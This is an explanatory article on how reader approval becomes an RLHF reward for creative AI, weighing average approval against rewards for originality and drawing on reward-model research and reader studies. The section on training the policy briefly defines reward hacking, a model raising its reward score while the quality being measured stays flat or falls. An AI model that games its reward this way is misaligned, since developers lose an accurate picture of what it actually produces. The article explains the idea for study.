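# Optimising for average approval versus rewarding originality in creative work

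## How readers' approval becomes a training reward

Average approval is a single score for a work, made by pooling many people's ratings or choices. Developers use such scores to train AI systems that write text or make images. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of writing, but this stage does not steer it towards stories that people enjoy. People then compare pairs of outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which output they would choose. Finally, the developers adjust the generating model, called the policy, until it produces outputs that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

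For mathematics and programming, developers have largely moved on to rewards that a program can verify, by checking an answer or running tests on code. No program can verify that a short story is good, and although developers can have a language model grade stories against written criteria, these cover only what their writers thought to include. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, argue that reward models fitted to people's choices remain useful for creative writing because those choices can carry information that is hard to write down.

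### Collecting the choices

Preference data are records of which of two outputs a person chose. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors took three to five seconds to pick the better clip, and could also call a tie or decline to compare. The researchers asked for comparisons because people found them easier to give than absolute scores in some domains. With about an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a movement that is hard to write a reward for by hand.

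OpenAI applied the method to written answers of many kinds in InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors who ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Some of the prompts were creative, and one illustrative example asks for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach and befriends a seal. The contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons labelled by only one person, so the data don't show whether a second reader would have reversed those verdicts. Ouyang and colleagues warned that where people disagree, aligning a model to the average preference "may not be desirable".

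Some preference data comes from sources other than hired raters. *StoryAlign* (2026) describes a set of about 100,000 preference pairs for training a reward model on stories. Roughly 6,000 pair stories by human writers, and the team dropped pairs with very little reader engagement. Other pairs came from a language model that wrote with and without guidance from a human-written continuation. The team assumed that the guided version was better and checked this on 20 pairs, so the preferences in this model-written group mostly reflect what the researchers expected readers to like.

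Image generators can learn in the same way. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the same sequence of comparisons, reward model and policy training for diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise step by step.

### Fitting the reward model

A reward model takes in a prompt and an output and returns one number, r. To connect these numbers with people's choices, researchers mostly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

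P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any difference in score into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as A's score rises further above B's. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates how likely one is to beat the other.

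Fitting means adjusting the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made. For each recorded pair, the training program computes a penalty, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is large when the rejected output has the higher score. Lowering the total penalty tends to raise the scores of chosen outputs and lower those of rejected ones. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change them.

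The more evenly readers split between A and B, the smaller the gap between the two rewards. Solving the formula for the gap gives r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P)). If 60 readers in 100 choose A and 40 choose B, the fitted gap is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. A 90 to 10 split gives 2.2, and an even split gives zero. The calculation uses only the number of readers who chose each piece, so the gap is 0.41 whether the 40 found B marginally better or thought it the best thing they had read in years.

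*ResponseRank* (2025) points out that the formula does encode some strength of preference, because a larger difference in value to the reader should make the choice more predictable. A reader who barely prefers A will sometimes pick B, while one who strongly prefers A hardly ever will. This works when votes split because individual readers waver, but it fails when 40 readers would choose B every time. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) show that it can also fail when readers agree. Nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone prefers sound medical advice to dangerous advice, so the formula assigns both improvements the same importance. They also note that real datasets usually hold only one comparison per pair, which is too few to estimate a frequency. They are concerned with how one developer should trade off answers to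 different prompts, but the same information is missing when readers disagree with each other.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey, treats reward learning as a kind of election. It shows that, with unlimited data and a fully flexible reward model, the fitted scores rank outputs by their Borda count, a voting rule based on each output's average chance of being preferred to a randomly drawn rival. The rule favours broad acceptability over intense support from a few. Many developers also reduce each pair to its majority verdict before fitting, so a 60 to 40 result counts the same as a unanimous one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that pooled comparisons do not recover a neutral "human preference". The score depends on which pairs people saw, how the developers modelled the labels and what penalty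 they minimised.

### Training the policy

Once the reward model is in place, its scores guide the policy's training. In Baldo and colleagues' creative-writing experiment, the policy wrote 16 stories for each prompt and the reward model scored them. The training program subtracted the mean of the 16 scores from each one, then made stories above the mean more likely and stories below it less likely. The experiment ran for 200 training steps, with 32 prompts in each.

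Developers usually restrain the policy with a second term, the KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues describe, the trained policy produces an output y with probability proportional to π_base(y) · e^(β r(y)), where π_base is the starting model, r(y) is the output's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose the starting model wrote A and B equally often, and readers split 60 to 40. At β = 1 the trained policy writes A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent, matching the readers' split. At β = 5 the shares are 88 and 12. At β = 10 they are 98 and 2, so the policy almost never writes the work that two readers in five preferred. Real training only approximates this formula, but strong optimisation still magnifies small gaps in score.

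Reward hacking means raising the reward score while what it was meant to measure stays the same or gets worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces the problem to Goodhart's law, the principle that an imperfect measure becomes unreliable once a system optimises hard for it.

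### Originality, diversity, quality and audience variance

Arguments about creative work often run together four properties that can come apart.

Originality is difference from work that already exists. A poem that a model copies word for word from its training data is not original, however much readers admire it. In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and Pan (2025) measure originality as the share of short word sequences in a text that never occurred in the training data. They warn that non-expert judges may favour good text that the model has memorised.

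Diversity is how much a model's outputs differ from one another, usually for the same prompt. For *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 answers, 604 compared time to a river. An earlier paper by Jiang and colleagues had described such answers as forming two clusters, rivers and weavers. In the new sample, weavers turned up in only 14 percent of answers, less often than sculptors and pickpockets, and many other images were rarer still. Time was one of the least diverse of the twelve topics studied, so the river figure is an extreme case.

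High diversity does not guarantee originality. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *CreativityPrism* that a model can give many different answers that are each commonplace, or one highly original answer that it never varies. They call originality "novelty". Quality is how well a work does what it sets out to do. They give the example of a string of random words, which would score very well on originality and diversity but convey nothing.

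Audience variance is how widely people's ratings of one work are spread. The comedy *Napoleon Dynamite* became the best-known example during the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how customers would rate films. On WNYC Studios' *Getting to Know You*, the journalist Clive Thompson described its ratings as "all five stars and one stars". After the contest, Slee (2009), in *Netflix Prize*, found that the winning entry's predictions for this film had a typical error of about 1.2 stars, the largest for any film with more than 50,000 ratings.

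Amendola, Marra and Quartin (2015), in *The evolving perception of controversial movies*, measure how much a film divides its viewers. On the film site IMDb, where viewers rate films from 1 to 10, the standard deviation of a film's ratings can be at most 4.5, when half the viewers give a 1 and half a 10. They divide each film's standard deviation by that maximum and count a film as polarised if the result is above 0.64, the value it would have if every rating were equally common. Only 3.6 percent of films with between 1,000 and 50,000 votes are polarised by this measure. They write that a divided audience may be a sign of artistic innovation, but a film can also divide people because it deals with religion or politics, or because it appeals to only one part of society.

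### Two stories and ten readers

An invented example shows how much depends on the way readers' ratings are pooled. Ten readers rate two stories from 1 to 10. All ten give story A a 6. Four give story B a 10, and the other six give it a 3. When asked to choose, each reader picks the story they rated higher.

| Pooling rule | Story A | Story B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all ratings | 6.0 | 5.8 | A |
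| Head-to-head choices | 6 readers | 4 readers | A |
| Mean of the top 30 percent of ratings | 6 | 10 | B |

The readers and their opinions are the same in every row, so the winner depends only on the pooling rule. Story A has no audience variance, while story B's ratings have a standard deviation of 3.43, or 0.76 on the scale of Amendola and colleagues, which is well into the polarised range.

The mean and the head-to-head vote both favour A here, but they can disagree. If the six cooler readers had given B a 5 instead of a 3, its mean would rise to 7.0, comfortably above A's, but it would still lose the vote by 6 to 4. The vote would also be 6 to 4 if the four admirers had given B a 7 instead of a 10. A reward model fitted to the choices receives the same data in all three cases, so it learns the same gap of 0.41 in A's favour.

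People disagree about which of these rules, if any, should train a system that makes creative work. Supporters of average approval want the reward to follow what most readers like. Critics say this penalises novel, difficult or experimental work, because such work divides readers as story B does. Some critics would reward originality directly, often with a quality gate, meaning that originality is rewarded only if the output reaches a minimum quality score. Others would change the pooling rule, either by counting only the most enthusiastic share of ratings (an upper-tail reward) or by rewarding audience variance itself. A further position is to stop pooling readers' ratings and train the system to a chosen or individual taste. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues for individual taste, because the "average user"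 of a pooled reward may not match any real person well.

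## The case for training on average approval

Many people who ask a chatbot for a story say almost nothing about what kind they want, so the developer has to choose a default, and everyone who makes a similar request will get something like it. If ten readers all found story A decent, but four loved story B and six disliked it, supporters of average approval would have the system write A. The system can't tell from a one-line prompt which readers would love B, and a service that disappoints six users in ten will lose many of them.

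People mostly write stories and make pictures for other people, and an audience's response is the most direct evidence of whether a piece has worked on them. This is true even if the piece most people prefer is not the better work of art. Readers put off by a novelist's difficult style can pick up another book, but the users of a general chatbot share one product. Max Read, in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, is sceptical of blind contests between human and AI prose, but he thinks that paying customers want smooth paragraphs for their cover letters and book reports, and that there is no real profit in thorny prose.

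An approval reward also limits the developer's say over taste. Rewarding originality requires someone to decide what counts as original, so a small team at one company would be deciding for millions of users. Under average approval, the developer defers to the raters. The choice of raters therefore matters, and OpenAI relied on only about 40 contractors for InstructGPT.

### Noise and taste

Single judgements of fiction are unreliable. A rater may be tired, or skim, or have just read something similar. Suppose that all readers would normally prefer the same story in a pair, but such accidents make each of them choose the other one 40 percent of the time. A majority of 11 readers is then wrong about 25 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2 percent. A reward model trained on tens of thousands of pairs averages out errors in a similar way, even when each pair has only one label,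 because sound choices about similar stories outweigh a lapse on one.

The calculation treats every minority vote as a mistake. If 40 readers in 100 have different taste, a larger panel measures the majority's taste more exactly without representing the other 40 any better. The argument from noise therefore depends on the assumption that readers share much of their taste. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) cite a 1982 study by the psychologist Teresa Amabile as evidence that expert readers agree closely when they rank prose and poetry. They look for shared taste in a much larger and less expert crowd.

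### Learning from Reddit votes

The stories in LitBench come from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where one user posts a premise, others answer it with stories, and readers upvote the ones they like. The forum had 18.9 million subscribers, according to the 2025 version of *LitBench*. Raw vote counts would make poor preference data, since an early story has longer to collect votes than a late one. Fein and colleagues therefore cleaned the data in several steps:

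- They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, along with very short and very long ones.
- They paired stories only where the vote counts differed by at least 25 percent and the winner had appeared later, so that it won despite having less time.
- Longer stories still won 65 percent of these pairs, so they discarded pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

Cleaning the data left 43,827 pairs for training, all from before 2023, and 2,480 newer pairs for testing. The cleaning made a large difference. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs without the rule about posting time levelled off at 65 percent accuracy on the test pairs. With that rule but no correction for length, it reached 70 percent and usually preferred the longer story.

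The best reward model trained on the cleaned pairs, a Bradley-Terry model with 8 billion parameters, picked the story with more votes 78 percent of the time, when chance would be 50 percent. The best off-the-shelf judge, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 73 percent on the same pairs using written criteria for good fiction. Reward models trained to write out their reasons before giving a verdict scored 72 percent. These results are encouraging for supporters of average approval because they show that readers' preferences are regular enough for a small model to learn, and that the votes contain information the larger model did not get from written criteria. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, so newer judges may have closed the gap. The test is still in use, and *EnGRICH*, published in October 2026, includes it among seven benchmarks for reward models.

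An upvote shows that someone on the forum liked a story enough to click, but not how much they liked it. The data doesn't include readers who give up halfway and don't vote. The 10-vote minimum also excludes a story that five people loved and nobody else noticed. Fein and colleagues add that votes also depend on social dynamics, humour, the time of posting and the author's reputation.

The reward model did much less well on other material. The team had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst of each set. Between 10 and 13 crowd-workers compared each pair. They preferred the one the reward model had picked as best 56.4 percent of the time, a small margin between the top and bottom of 64 stories. The reward model was right on 54 percent of pairs from LM Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, and on 48 percent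 from LAMP-Test, a set of edited drafts. A reward that predicts one audience's preferences well and another's hardly at all is weak evidence for a general taste that would suit everybody, though supporters can fairly answer that developers should collect broader data.

### What readers make of AI stories

General readers seem to like what current training produces. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg ran three experiments with 2,587 people in the United States for *Bot or not* (2026). In the first, each participant read and rated one of six short stories, three from literary journals and three written by ChatGPT 4.0. Participants rated the AI stories as better and more absorbing.

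The experimenters also told half the participants that a human had written their story and half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who had written it. Participants rated both kinds of story higher when told a human had written them. The Indian Express quotes Sears and Weisberg's summary: "People actually prefer AI-generated stories while believing that these stories are worse." In the other two experiments, participants read one human-written story and one AI-generated story and guessed which was which. Only 39.4 percent guessed correctly in one experiment, and 52 percent did in the other, which took place some months later.

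Sears and Weisberg suggest that AI fiction is more fluent, easier to follow and more upbeat, and that a model trained on huge amounts of text smooths over individual quirks. A supporter of average approval can accept this as a description of what most people enjoy. But the experiment used ChatGPT 4.0, which is several generations old, and only three stories on each side, so a different choice of journal stories might have changed the result. The readers were recruited online and are not the audience that literary editors had in mind. The study also did not compare a model before and after approval training, so it cannot show how much of the stories' appeal came from that training. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) also found that general readers favoured prompted AI prose, although readers with graduate training in writing did not.

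Tests with newer models had similar results but were less careful. The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence (2025) posted eight stories on his blog. Four were by ChatGPT 5, and the other four were by Lawrence and three other professional authors. Each was about 350 words long (PC Gamer, *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*), and 964 readers rated them (AI Central, *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors*). The AI stories scored higher on average and one of them scored highest, though Lawrence warned that the test was not rigorous. In March 2026, a New York Times quiz compared AI passages with published ones, and about 54 percent of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages (SmarterX, *The New York Times Pitted AI Against Legendary Authors*). The blogger mleddy's *AI or Humans?* (2026) points out that an AI had also chosen the human passages, and that not all of them were especially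 good.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (September 2026), a more controlled study, compared AI models with each other. Readers preferred stories by GPT-5 to stories by the older GPT-4o in 60 to 63 percent of votes, depending on how much reasoning GPT-5 did first. The Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, got only 43 percent against its non-reasoning model, V3, a result that could be chance. An AI judge given the same stories chose the reasoning model's in 59 of 60 pairs. This is a good reason to keep asking people, because a developer who relied on that judge would have trained on a near-unanimous preference that readers did not share. However, the readers agreed little with one another, and the researchers could not tell whether this came from taste, noise or stories too close in quality to separate.

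Liking a short passage may also be a poor guide to what people want from a book. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations* (2026), avid readers read 8,000-word excerpts and preferred the human translation. Sales data raise a similar doubt. Holloway, in *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*, describes a study of more than 14,000 self-published titles in which those with signs of AI generation sold less than human-written ones. Sales also depend on covers, marketing and reputation, so the study does not overturn the blind ratings, but it does measure what readers paid for.

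Read has a different worry about blind tests. He thinks people look for the passage that sounds human and then prefer it, so a recorded preference may be a guess about who wrote the text. If he is right, approval scores would shift as readers' ideas about AI style changed, even if their taste in stories stayed the same. The evidence on how much authorship matters is mixed. *Know Your Author* (2026), unlike Sears and Weisberg, found that labelling short fiction as human or AI made no reliable difference to its ratings.

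### How much novelty a crowd will reward

Supporters of average approval can argue that readers enjoy being surprised, so a reward based on readers' choices will already favour surprise. That is their answer to critics who say average approval punishes originality. Fein and colleagues read 50 of their Reddit pairs closely and found that the winners often had an unexpected twist, clever wordplay or surprising humour. In one 50-word winner, a singer bows to thunderous applause, then opens her microphone and pours out shampoo, revealing that she has been in the shower all along. The team also searched the full data for features that predicted votes, and found that stories tended to win if they referred to themselves as stories, for instance by addressing the reader, or had scenes with wit, irony or dark humour.

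Research on other arts is consistent with this. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne argued in *Aesthetics and Psychobiology* (1971) that liking follows an inverted U, rising as a work becomes more novel or complex and falling once the work is too much to take in. In *Are Atypical Things More Popular?* (2018), Jonah Berger and Grant Packard used software to sort song lyrics into themes and found that songs with themes less typical of their genre ranked higher on the Billboard download charts. All of these songs had already reached the charts, so the study shows that a hit can gain from being a little unusual, but it does not cover much stranger songs that never sold.

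The losing stories on Reddit give some idea of what voters won't tolerate. Many were dry or lacked feeling, and Fein and colleagues found some hard to finish because of confusing plots, strange diction or too many characters. Grammatical errors and incoherence did not explain most of the losses. The shower story is puzzling only for a second, whereas a story in an invented dialect takes effort on every line and may never become clear. A reward model cannot learn from votes to distinguish a demanding story that succeeds from a muddled one, since both lose. This evidence is thin, because it rests on the researchers' own reading of a small sample, and the features they extracted predicted only 61 percent of votes.

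If this is right, critics often overstate the case against average approval. A reward built from readers' choices should encourage a clever premise or a twist. The work at risk is more original than most readers prefer, though a minority may like it better for that. Someone who has read hundreds of ghost stories, for example, probably prefers stranger ones than the average rater does.

### The default as a ceiling

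The main objection is that a default set by majority taste limits what everyone gets. Readers with unusual taste get only what the majority will tolerate, and the effect is widespread because so many people use the same few systems. AI fiction already has a recognisable default style. 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* reports that researchers from the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind found that AI stories over-explain their themes and favour tidy, single-track plots. Asano and Bastos conclude that AI editing makes prose accessible at the expense of literary style, and that AI's contribution to fiction is more "a reduction of variance" than a gain in quality.

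A 2024 experiment suggests that creative work can become less varied even when each user is better off. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* describes how ordinary readers rated 293 short stories, some by people who could get ideas from an AI. Access to AI ideas made the stories more creative in readers' eyes, but also more alike. Each writer had good reason to accept the help, and the loss of variety appeared only across the whole collection. Average approval scores one work at a time, so it doesn't measure that loss.

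Supporters can reply that users who don't want the default can ask for something else. A reward model scores each output together with its prompt. If a user asks for a fragmented story with no resolution, raters who follow the instructions should prefer the answer that delivers one, and average approval would then favour difficult work when someone asks for it. On this view, the reader who loves story B only has to add one sentence to the prompt, and the six who would have disliked it don't get it by default.

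How well this works depends on the preference data. If few prompts ask for experimental work, the reward model has few examples to learn from and may favour the smooth prose that people generally like. Raters who dislike experimental fiction may also choose the more conventional of two answers whatever the prompt asked for, and some image models do override unusual requests. Developers could address both problems by collecting more prompts for experimental work and giving them to raters who enjoy it, while still averaging those raters' choices.

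Readers who do not know what to ask for are harder to help. People often discover a taste by coming across a book they would never have requested, and the four admirers of story B might not have been able to describe it beforehand. A developer could show several drafts, including a strange one, but only if strong optimisation has not already trained such drafts out of the model.

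## The case that average approval works against original art and writing

In December 1993, pollsters telephoned 1,001 American adults to ask what they liked in a picture, so that the Russian émigré artists Vitaly Komar and Alex Melamid could paint what the public wanted most. According to Dia Center for the Arts' *USA's Most Wanted*, which includes the pollsters' notes, Americans agreed to a surprising extent. They preferred traditional styles to modern ones and liked landscapes. The painting, *America's Most Wanted*, is a blue landscape the size of a dishwasher in which George Washington appears near present-day holidaymakers. The artists also painted a "least wanted" picture, a geometric abstraction.

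ARTMargins' *This is Not a Book*, a review of the artists' book about the project, concludes that the poll produced exactly what nobody wants. The review also recounts that Komar asked a statistics professor whether the figures would show that he and Melamid had each eaten half a chicken if Komar ate a whole one and Melamid ate none. The artists later polled more than a dozen countries. Gill, in *Artist Web Projects Spotlight*, calls the results astonishingly consistent, although the Dutch favoured abstraction.

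Critics of average approval fear a similar result from AI training, but the comparison is imperfect because Komar and Melamid asked about colour, size, subject and style separately. They then combined the winning answers into a painting that nobody had voted on. Gill notes that one person could choose abstract art in one answer and rural scenes in another. Preference data record choices between whole works, so raters could at least have rejected a painting that put Washington among holidaymakers.

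Melamid told The Nation (1994) that he had expected great discoveries from the poll and was shocked at how unsurprising the answers were. He thought this was "the fault of the poll, not the people". When he and Komar worked in a studio next to a carpet warehouse in New Jersey, truck drivers and customers watched them paint, and one young man offered $1,000 for a picture that Melamid considered serious art. People who had seen such work wanted it, but they could not have described it to a pollster. Every income group in the poll wanted much the same picture, which Melamid took as a sign of a united society. He defended popular taste and complained that Americans trust the people to elect a president but not to judge a painting. According to the pollsters' notes, regular museum visitors had less fixed opinions and welcomed more styles, so a single pooled answer probably suits them worst.

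### How division becomes a middling score

Critics argue that original work tends to divide its audience, so averaging people's ratings gives it a middling score. Training, they say, then makes a model produce such work very rarely, even when its score is only slightly lower than that of other work.

In *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, the essayist Gwern writes that most research on preference learning tries only "to predict mass popularity" and makes no attempt to learn what different people like. Gwern complains that researchers who do notice disagreement tend to dismiss it as noise. For example, the team behind direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training models directly on preference pairs, found that people disagreed about summaries as much as 35 percent of the time, and took this as a reason to let language models do the judging. *When Preferences Diverge*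 (2025) takes a similar approach to images, with a training method designed to reduce "the negative impact of minority samples". An annotator who disagrees with the others may have made a mistake or may have different taste, and counting how many people agree doesn't show which.

Pooling readers' votes hides the difference between a divisive work and a dull one. Suppose half of all readers choose a difficult story over any rival and the other half always reject it, so it wins 50 percent of its comparisons. A forgettable story that every reader prefers to half of its rivals also wins 50 percent. Those votes give a reward model fitted to them no basis for scoring the two differently, and it will score both below a pleasant story that wins 60 percent.

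Training favours a work that divides readers as long as most of them admire it. If 60 readers in 100 adored story B and 40 hated it, B would beat story A. Training penalises work that most raters vote against, whether it is original or just bad. Critics therefore need to show that usually only a minority of raters supports original work at first.

Art history offers some evidence that average approval works against original art. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, point out that Fauvism, Expressionism and abstract art were all rejected before critics came to value them. But these movements eventually won acceptance, and far fewer people remember the rejected experiments that never did. Reddit voters also like twists, and slightly unusual songs do well in the charts, which suggests that a modest amount of originality gains approval.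 The case against average approval is most plausible for work well outside what the average rater is used to.

Reward models also seem to be less accurate where people disagree. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) compared the scores of reward models and AI judges with human ratings of answers to open-ended questions. The scores matched the ratings substantially less well for answers that divided the annotators. A divisive poem's score may therefore be inaccurate even as an estimate of its average approval.

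### From a small gap to near absence

A 60 to 40 vote for A over B puts A's score ahead by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. If the starting model writes A and B equally often, the ideal policy's odds of writing A rather than B are exp(gap/β), which equals the readers' odds of 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. Here β is the strength of the KL penalty, the inverse of the β in the earlier formula, so a small value means strong optimisation.

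| β | Odds of A over B | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| 0.01 | about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 | almost 100% | almost none |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves a general version of this result and reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, an 80 to 20 split among readers becomes 99.9999 percent to 0.0001 percent. At 0.01, even a 51 to 49 split becomes 98 to 2. The critics' argument therefore requires only that original work be slightly less popular than the alternative.

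Real training does not reach these figures, and the calculation assumes the reward model has measured the split correctly, which is doubtful for divisive work.

Xiao, Li and colleagues had earlier called this problem "preference collapse" in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), because the trained model virtually disregards minority preferences. They attributed it mostly to the starting model. Even at β = 1, the trained model matches the readers' split only if the starting model wrote A and B equally often. If the starting model wrote A nine times as often, a 60 to 40 vote for A produces 93 percent A. If it never wrote B, the trained model won't either, whatever the vote. This works against original writing because a model trained to predict ordinary text will usually assign strange text a low probability before anyone votes.

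Xiao and colleagues checked two small language models and found that, for many pairs of answers, the starting model gave nearly all the probability to one answer. They suspect this comes partly from length, since every extra word makes an answer less probable. If so, the imbalance they measured doesn't only reflect style or opinion.

Xiao and colleagues' remedy was to replace the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability across many answers, set at exactly the strength that makes the ideal policy match the reward model's split. Almost every possible string of words is gibberish, so the bonus also encouraged spreading probability over gibberish, and the smaller model stopped producing readable text. They then limited the bonus to answers to which the starting model gave a reasonably high probability, and kept the ordinary penalty for the rest. This reduced the mismatch between the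 policy and the reward model by 29 percent for one language model and 41 percent for the other. However, the fix is poorly suited to experimental writing, because very unusual prose is likely to fall below the threshold and get the ordinary penalty instead.

Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into one part that keeps the trained model close to the starting model and another that rewards variety, so developers can set each separately. They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model. When asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, the model trained with DPO repeatedly wrote about a Dr Amelia. Their version varied the names and family relationships, and it produced far fewer garbled words than the usual method of sampling more randomly did.

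The method worked best at a setting between standard training and a full match with readers' preferences, and quality fell beyond that point. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise may be the reason. The annotators behind their training data disagreed 37 percent of the time, apparently often at random, and favouring the majority filters out some of that noise. Supporters make the same argument, and it is a real difficulty for critics because a setting that preserves minority preferences, such as those of the 40 readers who love story B, also preserves careless ratings.

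Two later papers explain the cause differently. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximising average reward, and treats the KL penalty as a restraint that developers must tune carefully. It proposes dividing each output's reward by the probability of producing it, so that rare outputs receive more reward. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) shows that with a weak penalty the ideal result of training is concentrated on a few outputs, so better optimisation would not help. The two accounts are compatible, because with no penalty the ideal policy would always write A, even after a 51 to 49 vote, and a weak penalty changes this very little.

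Whichever diagnosis is right, developers could fix much of this step and still use a pooled reward. A policy that matched the 60 to 40 split would write story B two times in five. Gwern's short note on the same site, *Generative AI mode collapse*, suggests why developers have had little reason to make this fix: preference training often makes each default output look better, while the loss of variety shows up only across a large collection. A user who asks for one poem and gets a neat rhyming one can't tell that almost everyone else got rhymes too.

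### Disagreement removed before training

The 60 to 40 calculation applies only if the reward model is trained on split votes, and most of these were excluded from the training of HPSv3, a reward model for images. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 1.17 million comparisons between images made for the same prompt. The team admitted only annotators who could match the verdicts of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Between 9 and 19 of these annotators judged each pair, and the team trained on a pair only if confidence in the annotators' verdict was above 95 percent, which would have excluded a pair that split them 6 to 4.

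The filter did not cover the choices that people had made on Discord while using the image generator Midjourney, which Ma and colleagues also included. Each of these records one user's pick, with no panel to check it. For the rest of the data, they present high agreement as a mark of quality. Their annotators agreed 76.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 59.9 percent for the previous version of the dataset. Ma and colleagues also designed the reward model to include uncertainty in its scores, to cope with annotators' errors.

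Developers have good reasons to filter out pairs of pictures that divide annotators. When 95 percent of annotators prefer a picture of a normal hand to one of a hand with seven fingers, that is the kind of verdict a developer wants. A pair that divides them evenly may contain two equally good pictures. But Guo and colleagues argue that the discarded disagreement is "precisely where unconventional and anti-aesthetic preferences would appear". They add that almost 89 percent of the annotators were between 18 and 40.

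Filtering out pairs with divided votes can hurt unusual work in a different way from averaging. A reward model trained without the divided votes on blurred photographs still has to score such photographs, and it learns to do so from the pairs that remain. In most of those, presumably, the sharp picture won easily. The model may then learn to penalise blur in every picture, when all the votes together would have shown that some people like it in some pictures.

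### Reward models and requests for unconventional images

Supporters of average approval say that anyone who wants strange work can ask for it. Guo and colleagues tested whether image reward models take such requests into account.

The researchers started with 300 ordinary image captions and a list of 12 visual qualities, such as lighting, colour, detail and emotion. For each caption, they picked two to four qualities at random and had Alibaba's language model Qwen3-VL rewrite the caption to ask for the kind of lighting, colour and so on that people usually rate poorly. A plain street scene might become a request for a dim, smudged one. Several image generators then made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten caption. Qwen3-VL judged which picture fitted the rewritten caption better, and the researchers dropped ties. They then gave each reward model the rewritten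 caption and both pictures, and checked which picture it scored higher.

BLIP-L and CLIP-L, included for comparison, are models that measure how well a picture matches a text and were not tuned on people's preferences. The last column gives a second measure, the area under the ROC curve, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Scorer | Tuned on preferences | Chose the fitting picture | Area under the curve |
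|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-L | No | 96.5% | 0.89 |
| CLIP-L | No | 91.3% | 0.81 |
| PickScore | Yes | 85.1% | 0.71 |
| HPS | Yes | 83.5% | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76.2% | 0.71 |
| MPS | Yes | 70.6% | 0.58 |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 56.5% | 0.53 |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38.1% | 0.39 |

HPSv3 did worse than chance, usually giving the higher score to the conventionally attractive picture even though the prompt asked for something else. The prompts were not too hard to understand, since BLIP-L, an older and simpler model, got almost every pair right. Guo and colleagues conclude that preference tuning caused the bias. They don't call it a malfunction, because HPSv3 finds pictures that people in general consider beautiful, as its makers intended.

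The results vary a lot between reward models, which weakens any general claim about average approval. PickScore was also trained on people's choices, yet it did about as well as GPT-5, which chose the fitting picture 85.3 percent of the time. The percentages may also overstate how well some scorers did. For most of them, the published figures add up only if the unconventional picture was the right answer in roughly nine pairs out of ten, so a scorer that tended to choose it would get a high percentage. The area under the curve is less affected by this imbalance, and on that measure PickScore beats chance by a smaller margin. HPSv3 comes last on both measures.

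In a narrower test, the team generated pictures of happy people and edited them to change only the expression. When the prompt described an angry face, HPSv3 scored the angry version higher than the happy one just 19 percent of the time. The rate was 32 percent for fear and 44 percent for sadness, while BLIP's rates for the three emotions were 96, 79 and 95 percent. This is strong evidence of a bias toward happy faces, because the pictures in each pair differed in little else.

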